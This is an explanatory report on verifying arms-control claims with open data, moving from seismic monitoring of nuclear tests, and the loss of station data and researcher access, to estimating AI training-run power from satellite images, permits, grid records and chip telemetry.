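On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada National Security Site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), a Reuters report, says the purpose was to improve detection of decoupled explosions like the one Washington alleges. The Energy Department details that Reuters reported do not include the size of the charge or any measurements.

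With a charge of known size, nearby seismometers can measure how much the chamber weakens the waves at each frequency. These measurements could narrow the range of possible decoupling factors, now 7 to 40, which is the main source of uncertainty in the yield estimates. They could also show how decoupling changes the P/S ratio, and so whether the Makanchi signal looks like that of a muffled explosion. The team added radioactive tracers to the explosives, which should help show how gas from such a blast moves through the rock.

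Applying the results to Lop Nor will take some care, because the rock, depth and shape of the chamber all affect decoupling, and nobody outside China knows what chamber, if any, was used in 2020. A chemical explosion also produces much more gas than a nuclear one of the same yield, so the pressure in the chamber will differ. Outside scientists can use the experiment to test the American allegation only if the government publishes the size of the explosive charge, the chamber's dimensions and the nearby waveforms.

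## 2019–2026: how access to seismic data can be lost

Outsiders can check a claim about a nuclear test only while stations keep sending recordings and scientists are free to study them. A government can stop a station on its territory from sending data, an agency can stop funding a network, and a state can prosecute people for their research. Host states caused the best-documented interruptions so far.

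### Russian stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded from satellite images and ship tracking that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

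Russia hosts seven of the treaty's 80 radionuclide stations. By 13 August 2019, only two of the seven were still sending data to Vienna, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). The treaty's seismic stations depend on their host countries in the same way.

Reuters compared the dates of the failures with a simulation of the radioactive plume published by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO:

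| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated plume arrived | Sending again by 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | No |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | No |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | No |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Yes |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not stated | Yes |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", which could explain why several failed together. But Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo each stopped sending data on the day the simulated plume arrived or the day before, which makes a deliberate shutdown plausible. Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, does not fit that pattern.

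On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, called the transmission of data "strictly voluntary" and said the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. The CTBTO could not readily compel Russia to send the data, because the treaty is not in force. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) explains that the CTBTO funded the stations but Russia's Defence Ministry ran them. Digital signatures can reveal changes to a station's data but cannot stop a host from withholding it.

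The outage may have delayed the evidence without destroying it. Anne Pellegrino, a Middlebury researcher, thought the stations had probably kept recording. Zerbo said that Peleduy and Bilibino were sending the missing data, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). A complete seismic record is still useful if it arrives two weeks late, but governments may already have acted on a claim by then.

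Russia has since completed its 32 IMS stations, according to CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*. It revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023 but remains a signatory.

### Gaps in data from China

The treaty's stations in China began sending data to Vienna only on 1 January 2014, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). China had signed the treaty more than 17 years earlier.

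Another interruption began in 2018 and lasted until the end of August 2019. A CTBTO spokeswoman said in April 2020 that all five Chinese stations had sent data continuously since then, The Hindu reported. The State Department accused China of blocking the transmissions. China's foreign ministry said the country had fulfilled its international obligations.

The gap overlaps with the year when the State Department says China probably carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments, but this does not show that China stopped the data to hide them. The spokeswoman made her statement two months before the alleged test of June 2020, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese stations were sending data that day.

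Outsiders could not request the data, so they learned of these gaps from officials and journalists. A gap at a GSN station is easier to discover because anyone can request the data for the missing hours from the archive.

### Open stations in Russia and China

The GSN's first Russian station opened in 1988 at Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, in partnership with the Russian Academy of Sciences. According to a maintenance log in IDA's *Station Details*, the local operator replaced the station's main seismometers on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Cooperation at the station therefore survived the first days of the war. The log has no later entry, so it does not show whether the station is sending data now.

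In July 2025 the Seismological Society of America reported that the GSN was still broadcasting data from the deserts of western China, the region that includes Lop Nor. The society did not say how many of the network's stations in China or Russia were working.

A reader can check any of these stations by requesting its last hour of data. An empty reply would not show whether the host had cut the connection or a cable had failed. Analysts who suspected a deliberate stoppage at Nilore in 1998 likewise had little evidence beyond its timing.

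### Who pays for the open network

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for EarthScope's part of the GSN, decided to combine its seismic facility with a similar one for satellite positioning. In June 2024, EarthScope submitted a proposal to run the combined facility. The new funding was due to begin in October 2025 and last five to ten years. The funding review was still under way in May 2025, according to slides by EarthScope (2025).

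The archive kept working after October 2025, and in May 2026 a USGS seminar notice described the GSN as supplying data critical for hazard monitoring and national security. Continued operation does not show whether the network has as much money as before, or enough to replace ageing equipment.

Published counts of GSN stations vary. EarthScope reported about 160 real-time stations in slides from May 2025, and the Seismological Society of America reported roughly 150 two months later. Barnhart's seminar notice, *ANSS Seminar 5/21* (2026), gives approximately 140. The network may have lost about 20 stations in a year, or the counts may cover different sets of stations. According to EarthScope's *GSNAC Spring 2025 Public Report* (2025), the network's advisory committee was still working out what qualified a station as a GSN "affiliate".

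None of these figures is the share of stations delivering usable data, and a station can be online while part of it is broken. In 2008 one of the Obninsk station's north-south channels recorded no usable ground motion for 27 days. Such a fault can matter for identifying an explosion, because horizontal sensors record much of the S-wave motion. The following spring a damaged circuit board briefly disabled a vertical channel. The advisory committee's working group on data quality plans to develop tools for assessing stations and use them to decide which need maintenance first.

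The committee had worried about money for some time. The agenda in EarthScope's *GSNAC Spring 2023 Public Report* (2023) included "sustaining NSF support" and showing how people used the data. One suggestion was a Google Scholar page to track publications that cited the network.

Open access makes it harder to show that a network's data are useful. The CTBTO knows who uses its archived data because every research group signs a contract. A scientist can download GSN data, find nothing suspicious and never publish. That check was useful, but the network's managers have little evidence of it to show the agency that funds the network.

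The treaty system also has a funding problem. In August 2026 SWP reported that US contributions to the CTBTO for that year "remain pending". They may still be paid, but the United States helps to fund both the treaty network and the open one, and the two share some stations. Budget decisions in Washington could therefore weaken both at the same time.

### The arrest of Youlin Chen

Youlin Chen is a Chinese-born American seismologist who lives in the Boston area and has published on North Korea's nuclear tests. On 5 November 2024, Chinese state security officers arrested him at Beijing's international airport as he prepared to fly home. He was charged with espionage on 1 May 2025 and could face life imprisonment or, if the case is judged especially grave, death. The arrest became public in July 2026 through a Reuters report, which AsiaOne carried as *China detains US seismologist who has studied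 North Korean nuclear tests* (2026).

Most public information about the case comes from Chen's family and advisers. His wife, Yufang Rong, also a seismologist, says Chinese officials have interrogated him more than 100 times about his work on North Korea. Eric Lebson of Global Reach, a nonprofit organisation advising the family, says Chen did the research with Chinese academics, using publicly available Chinese data. Lebson told the Associated Press that Chen works for EMR Solutions & Technology, a Florida consulting firm, and has never had a security clearance (*Wife of detained Chinese American scientist hopes Trump brings up his case*, Boston 25 News).

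Reuters reviewed a December 2020 paper by Chen on the magnitudes of North Korea's six tests and ways to distinguish them from earthquakes. According to its cover, Chen wrote it for the State Department's arms control bureau and it was "approved for public release", which supports the claim that the work was unclassified in the United States. Some of the recordings came from China, according to Samson (2026), in *Boston seismologist’s family breaks silence after 2 years of secret detention*, and the cover does not establish how China classified them.

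China has said much less. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the "relevant US person" was suspected of activities that endangered national security and broke Chinese law, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Youlin Chen?*. He gave no details and rejected the term "wrongful detention". The claim that China is prosecuting Chen for using public data therefore rests on accounts from his family and advisers.

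Chinese law may allow such a prosecution even if the data were public when Chen used them. Human-rights groups argue that the authorities can retroactively classify public information as a state secret, which could implicate anyone who had possessed or shared it. If so, using only open archives would not protect a scientist from this risk.

Another explanation, from Lebson, is that China wants Chen's expertise to help it conceal nuclear tests by decoupling. He says experts his group consulted expressed a similar concern. No public evidence confirms this explanation, and Chinese scientists can read Chen's published work anyway.

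The US government designated Chen as wrongfully detained in March 2026, and President Trump raised the case with President Xi Jinping in May and September. As of September, Chen had not gone on trial. On 19 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Reuters that an aide had raised the case again, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says aide raised cases of two Americans detained in China*. Chen was still in detention, and American officials were considering sanctions and a stronger travel warning for China.

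The case could discourage cooperation that open archives cannot replace. Much of the evidence about the disputed 2010 North Korean event came from temporary stations that scientists had to install and run in northeastern China. Researchers may now be less willing to travel for such work, and Chinese colleagues may be less willing to share recordings, though it is too early to measure the effect.

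### What safeguards could prevent

Copies of the archive, stations run by several countries, and recordings from neighbouring states could each reduce some of these risks but not others.

| Safeguard | If a host state cuts off a station | If a funder withdraws | If a state prosecutes a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored archives | Saves past records only | Saves past records, but does not keep stations running | Keeps data available abroad, but does not protect the person |
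| Stations run by several countries | Helps only if other stations lie outside the host's control | Prevents a complete loss | No protection |
| Recordings from neighbouring states | Works if the signal is strong enough | Works if someone else pays for the stations | Avoids using the state's own data, but may not avoid a charge |

A mirror of the GSN would be cheap to store. Suppose 150 stations record three directions of motion at 40 samples a second, with four bytes for each sample. A year of data would take up:

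150 × 3 × 40 × 4 × 31.5 million seconds = about 2.3 terabytes.

EarthScope (2025) added 218 terabytes of geophysical data to its archive in the year to September 2025, so these GSN channels would account for only about 1 percent of that. Copying the whole archive would be a much bigger job, but a university could easily keep the recordings most relevant to nuclear tests, though it would also need the instrument responses. Copies in several countries would make it easier to notice if someone had altered or removed a recording.

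An American withdrawal would not end open global seismology, because France has run its own global network, GEOSCOPE, since 1982. The FDSN, the international federation behind the common data formats, lists stations from many countries. Liang and Vecsey (2025) report in *Working Group I meeting minutes* that one of its lists had 206 stations and another 221, and that the group wanted to find out why they differed. Some of these stations belong to the GSN, so fewer would remain if American funding ended.

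Shared operation gives less protection against a host state, because even a station run by five countries needs the host's permission. Local experts can keep a station working when foreign engineers cannot visit, as the sensor replacement at Obninsk suggests. EarthScope and the USGS train local staff but usually have their own employees install the most important upgrades.

Neighbouring stations are the best protection against a host country that withholds data. In 2019 Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, told Reuters that the international network was "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event". This is true of a large underground explosion, whose waves reach stations around the world. The argument is weaker for the Nyonoksa accident, because Zerbo's simulation kept the plume almost entirely over Russia. Norwegian monitors detected a small rise in radioactive iodine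 in the days after the accident but did not link the two.

Losing one nearby station can greatly weaken the monitoring of small underground explosions. Without the Nilore record, Kvaerna's upper limit on the size of India's tests of 13 May 1998 would have been three to five times as high. Neighbouring countries can reduce the effect of such losses by adding stations before a dispute begins. In 2024 EarthScope and Uzbekistan's emergencies ministry built a new GSN station at Jizzax, adding to the open coverage of Central Asia.

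Recordings from neighbouring countries also let scientists study a test site without using data from the country under suspicion, but they offer less protection to someone in Chen's position. If his wife's account is right, the interrogators were interested in his methods and findings about nuclear tests, so he would have been at risk wherever the waveforms came from.

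## 2023–2026: public data that could reveal large AI data centres

Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit large AI training runs or make developers report them. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to fit a model to its data. The number of operations the chips perform is an imperfect proxy for how dangerous the model might be, but a treaty can set a limit on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments may want such limits if the risk of catastrophe becomes more apparent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that states may not accept these limits without a way to check on their rivals.

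Both works are mainly about checks by governments. People outside government might want their own evidence, for the same reason seismologists did in the dispute over Soviet yields. A government could accuse a rival of a secret training run, or deny one of its own, and keep its evidence classified.

Seismic data suit outside checkers because of five properties:

- An explosion sends a physical signal off the site, whether or not the tester wants it to.
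- Stations record continuously and cover most of the world.
- Seismologists can calibrate their methods on explosions of known size and position.
- Anyone can download the raw records and repeat an analysis.
- The archive goes back decades, so Richards and Kim could compare the Kara Sea event with an earlier Soviet test.

No public source on data centres has all five. But the checker has more time than with an explosion, which is over almost at once. A training run lasts for months in a building that stands for years, so even monthly observations could be frequent enough.

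### How much power a training run needs

Electric power is the most useful measure of size, because it determines how much cooling and supply equipment a site needs. The number of chips in a run is:

chips = operations / (speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds)

A training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips if each can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other overheads, the site needs 45 MW. A run of 10^25 operations in the same time needs a tenth as many chips and 4.5 MW. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26.

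The assumed speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100 chip doing 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation compiles its database of AI data centres. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, a speed Epoch calls one H100-equivalent. At 40 percent of that speed, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

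Three entries in Epoch AI's database, *Google Omaha*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*, show how much power this takes on hardware in use in 2026. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. The last column adds Epoch's default allowance for cooling and other losses, which is 20 percent for companies such as Google and 40 percent for most others.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | IT power per H100-equivalent | Site power for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
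|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 kW | 23 MW |
| VNET, Inner Mongolia | 123,000 | 221 MW | 1.8 kW | 41 MW |
| Huawei, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 48 MW |

45 MW is therefore still about right for the Huawei chips that Epoch thinks both Chinese sites use, while Google's chips need about half as much. A run of 10^25 operations would take 2 to 5 MW.

Newer chips will reduce these figures. Epoch projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will add 705,000 H100-equivalents but only 158 MW of IT power. If Google keeps its existing chips in place, the new ones could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days on about 4 MW, the same power that the original estimate gives for a run of 10^25.

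A developer can also draw less power by taking longer. The 45 MW run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and spreading it over a year would cut the power to 11 MW.

The largest runs are much easier to see. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and the computing used for the leading models grows about fivefold a year. On the hardware in the table, a 90-day run the size of Grok 4's would need roughly 120 to 240 MW, and one five times larger would need at least 580 MW.

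### What the candidate sources cover

| Source | Publisher | How often | Finest detail | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free satellite images | European Space Agency, NASA, Google Earth | Frequent for the agency's Sentinel-2, irregular for Google Earth | 10 m for Sentinel-2, finer on Google Earth | Worldwide |
| Commercial satellite images | Airbus, Vantor, Planet Labs and others | On order | 30 cm or better | Worldwide, if the sky is clear |
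| Thermal infrared images | SatVu | On order | 3.5 m | Potentially worldwide |
| Grid records | Utilities and grid operators | When they announce new connections | One substation | Best documented in the United States |
| Permits | Local authorities | Mostly before construction | Individual generators and turbines | Many US localities, patchy elsewhere |
| EU energy reports | European Commission | Yearly | National totals | EU members |
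| Customs data | National customs agencies | Usually monthly | A product category and a partner country | Most trading countries |
| Company documents | Owners, builders and suppliers | Yearly or irregular | Sometimes one site | Wherever companies choose or have to disclose |

### Satellite images

Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show cleared land, roads and new roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used them, with finer images from Google Earth, to check claims by the builder Khazna about a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, which supports the claim.

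In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows bare ground where part of the hall would stand, and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it first promised an operational site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. Anyone can repeat this check using the archive, which includes an image of construction yards at the site from five months before the first announcement.

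Estimating a site's power takes finer images. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Analysts at Epoch identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then they calculate:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

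The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment.

A building at Google's Omaha site provides a good calibration for the model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies about 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons a minute.

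Agreement is not always that close. Epoch's further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor for 95 percent is about 1.7. This is slightly better than the factor of two the US government quoted for Soviet yields before calibration, and worse than the 1.3 it expected afterwards. Epoch tuned its model on some of the same cases it used for testing, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, which they recognised as unrealistic.

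Converting power into computing capacity adds another error, because the result depends on the type of chip, much as a yield estimated from seismic magnitude depends on the type of rock. Huawei's site needs almost twice as much power per H100-equivalent as Google's, so assuming the wrong chips can nearly double or halve the result. Epoch usually infers the chip type from estimates of which company owns which chips.

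In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued that it was difficult to determine power use, chip type or chip numbers from satellite images. The calibrations partly overcome this difficulty for power use, but not for chip type or numbers. Baker and colleagues, including Heim, consider satellite images a supplement to stronger methods such as monitoring devices attached to chips.

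### A 42 MW building in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's Horinger site shows that images can be used to estimate the power of a building near the 45 MW threshold. Epoch puts the IT power of Building 1 at 42 MW and its capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, these could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 77 days. With an error factor of 1.4, the building's IT power could be from 30 to 59 MW, so it could be above or below the threshold.

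Analysts judged the building was operating in June 2025 because some of its fans had coloured fringes in the image. Satellites often record different colours a moment apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each. In March 2026, water vapour above some of the towers suggested they were still running. Building 4 had no visible vapour that day and still had a crane over it, so Epoch did not count it as fully operational until May.

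This evidence has long gaps. Epoch's timeline for Horinger, for example, has no observation between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, which is enough time for a developer to have started and finished two 90-day training runs. A nine-month gap would make a seismic station almost useless for monitoring nuclear tests, but it matters less for finding data centres because they rarely disappear.

Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. The work at Horinger began with an official ceremony in October 2023, so nobody had to search for the site. Kvaerna had a similar advantage because India had announced its tests of 13 May 1998.

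Even in the United States, analysts usually start with a tip. Epoch's analysts learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images are well suited to finding data centres without prior information, and concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. Epoch says that many sites below 100 MW may be missing from its database, which had 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November Epoch estimated that the database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent.

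Commercial prices for images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering Inner Mongolia, about 1.2 million square kilometres, would cost about $18 million. The sharpest images cost more.

Some buildings would be hard to recognise even in those. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in a smaller space.

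Satellite images come closest to having the five properties of seismic data. They record a physical signal, cover the world and have a long archive, and analysts can calibrate them on known sites. Access to raw records is weaker, because the free images are too coarse for counting fans and the sharp ones are commercial products. Epoch AI has reduced this problem by releasing images it commissioned (Epoch AI, 2025). Its data are free to reuse with credit (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

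### Thermal infrared

Heat is the nearest equivalent to a seismic wave, since a data centre must emit it whenever its chips are working. The 100 MW planned at Ajman, spread over a footprint of 100,000 square metres, would average 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as midday sunlight. The cooling units would concentrate much of this heat in a smaller area.

SatVu, a commercial operator, launched its HotSat-2 thermal-imaging satellite on 30 March 2026. Its resolution of up to 3.5 m should be enough to distinguish a row of cooling units from the hall beside it. But the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research and gives no example of a satellite sizing a data centre this way. Someone would first have to calibrate the method on sites of known power, in different weather and with different kinds of cooling. Evaporative towers release much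 of their heat in water vapour, so estimates based on their surface temperature may be too low.

Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating. This requires someone to fly a drone nearby, which is unlikely to be possible at a secret site.

### Grid records and permits

The best example of grid records comes from Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI built its Colossus data centre. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marked with two substations, an existing one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. Later images show a third, about the same size as the second, which suggests another 150 MW. The utility had already said in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 more, so the images only confirmed its account. Epoch's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, so the utility's documents were much more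 precise.

These documents give the agreed supply, which may be more than the site uses. They also omit power that a company generates itself. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was to rely on its own gas turbines at first and connect to the grid later. Coverage also varies between grid operators. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported large new loads in 2024, many of them data centres, but an operator elsewhere may publish nothing comparable.

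Permits often give more detail. Data centres normally keep diesel generators for backup power, and US developers need air-quality permits for them because they pollute. Many local authorities publish the permit documents online, which list the number of generators and the capacity of each. The plans for one Amazon site that Anthropic will use include 238 generators. Total backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it can be much lower.

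TechSpot reports that analysts at Epoch used land-use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, at 691 MW.

Outsiders can also check whether a company is complying with its permits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. The federation calls this a clear violation, while Epoch says only that xAI may have installed turbines before receiving permits. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

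Most permits come before construction, so they can give early warning, which seismology cannot. But plans change, as when Crusoe, a data-centre developer, cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Comparing sources helps with this. Epoch's six sources for Abilene gave 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Permits and grid records would be unreliable evidence if a government were hiding its own project, because the government could exempt the site or keep the papers secret. Some documents do appear in less transparent countries. In September 2026, for example, a local government in China announced that Huawei had filed the completion papers for another building at Horinger.

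### What the EU collects and what it publishes

The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use, floor area, server capacity and data traffic. That minimum is about one-ninetieth of the 45 MW threshold, so the rule should cover a site capable of a 10^25 run. Operators first reported in September 2024 and have had to do so every May since, according to CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*.

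The EU regulation requires the European Commission to keep the reported information confidential and publish its database only in aggregate. National governments have the same duty of confidentiality, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). As with the treaty data in Vienna, officials get detailed records and the public gets much less. The treaty data at least come from instruments, whereas the EU's figures come from the data centre operators.

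The European Commission presents the totals on an online dashboard. Data centres in the EU used 20.7 terawatt-hours in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before, according to *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*, from the Greek news site Dnews. A 10^26 run at 45 MW would account for less than half a percent of that total and about 2 percent of the year's increase. Some reports are also missing, so the run could easily go unnoticed, though it might stand out in the total for a country with few data centres.

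Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, tried to get figures for individual sites. It found that 44 of the 186 Dutch data centres above 500 kW published their electricity use, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Requests in other member states often failed because officials said they did not have the information or considered it confidential. In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The convention's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible.

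The European Commission proposed a partial change the same month. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* would give individual sites a public label. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The law firm Philip Lee says the labels would appear by 15 August 2027 and annually after that.

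Lighthouse Reports objects that the labels rate efficiency instead of giving the raw data. An efficiency rating does not show a site's size, since a 1 MW site and a 100 MW site can be equally efficient. Publishing each site's yearly electricity use would be far more helpful, although a yearly figure could still hide a short run. If a site ran at 45 MW for 90 days and was idle for the rest of the year, its average would be only 11 MW.

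### Customs data and company documents

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while thousands of data centres have nothing to do with AI. Their proposal depends on inspections and supply-chain access. Outsiders have neither, and the nearest public substitute is customs data.

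Customs agencies usually publish the value of imports by product category and country of origin. The categories mix AI chips with other electronics, and the totals do not show where goods go after import, so they do not reveal a data centre's location. Epoch does not list customs records among its sources for finding or sizing sites.

Customs data might show that a country has acquired a lot of hardware. Epoch puts the cost of servers and networking at about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, the equipment for a training run of 10^26 operations costs $0.5 to 0.9 billion, which might be noticeable in the monthly imports of a small country but not in those of the United States or China. Customs data would also miss smuggled chips and those made domestically, such as Huawei's.

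Company documents can be more specific than any other source. Crusoe's impact report for 2024 gave the power capacity and the number of chips at Abilene. Analysts can calculate power from the number and type of chips. Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment, and trusts this method more than counting fans.

Company statements are weak evidence because the company being checked writes them. Khazna's statements about Ajman show how far a press release can be ahead of actual construction. Documents from suppliers and contractors are somewhat better, since these firms have less reason to protect the owner's account, but a secret project would probably forbid them to publish anything.

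### What would escape notice

The sources differ most in what they can show near the two thresholds:

| Source | Site of about 45 MW | Site of about 4.5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Measurable at a known location, easily missed in a search | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| Thermal infrared | Plausible but untested | Untested |
| Grid records | Visible if the utility announces the connection | Could use an existing supply, such as the 8 MW substation in Memphis |
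| Permits | Generators visible where authorities publish the papers | Looks like an ordinary data centre |
| EU totals | Usually hidden | Hidden |
| Customs data | At most a rise in a small country's imports | Hidden |
| Company documents | Only if someone discloses the site | Only if someone discloses the site |

A developer who wanted to avoid attention could divide a large training run among small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100 chips spread over 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to expose a secret data centre. A run of 10^26 operations would need only four such sites. Dividing the work makes training less efficient, but they expect that a state determined to break an agreement would accept the loss of efficiency. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above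 10 MW, many of which could house a cluster of that size.

Efficiency gains will make this problem worse. A 1-kiloton explosion at a given site sends out the same waves now as it did in 1961, so better seismic networks have steadily reduced what a tester can hide. The power needed to train an AI model of a given ability, by contrast, is falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and that better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of about three each year. Together, these trends would reduce the power needed almost fivefold a year. A model that takes 45 MW to train today would take about 9 MW a year from now and 2 MW in two years.

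Public data are therefore much better suited to an agreement about the largest training runs of the day, which need hundreds of megawatts, than to one that permanently bans models above a fixed level of ability.

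## What public data cannot show about AI computing, and who could run an open archive

Satellite images and permits can show that a building draws 45 MW, but not what the chips inside are doing. An underground explosion is over almost at once and sends out a mix of waves that few other events produce. A data centre draws power for months, and from outside it looks much the same whether its chips are training a model, answering users' requests (inference) or running a scientific simulation. A government could therefore lie about how it uses a site even if it truthfully reports the site's size.

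### Measurements at the chip

When many chips train a model together, their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, because they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power before the next step. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models whether these swings could disturb a power grid. In its model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and power drops by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. An inference server adds and removes requests at every step, so its power use should vary without a regular cycle.

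The most accurate measurements come from sensors at the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables feeding a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models, in training and in inference, and of 25 other workloads. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step, which makes the power dip.

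Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into the chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and data traffic once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs, including physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but it mistook about 3 percent of the other work for training. At a site with 10,000 chips serving users, that would mean about 300 false alarms per round of checks.

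Both teams found that deliberately disguised training was harder to recognise, with accuracy as low as 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases. The operator's own software also reads the counters, so they would need protection against tampering before a verifier could rely on them.

Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU, fitted a model only to the permitted work, and flagged anything that did not fit. This reverses the template search used in seismology, where a match to a known explosion raises the alarm. The check caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms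 an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain.

This check requires an inspector to visit the site and record the permitted work. If the recording is incomplete or the operator has interfered with it, the check can miss training without any sign of a problem.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying computing work by its power use would be difficult against a determined state, though perhaps feasible with temporary access to the code. The newer results are more encouraging, but they all depend on a sensor on or beside the chip, which no outside scientist could install without the operator's consent.

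### Measurements at the site's power supply

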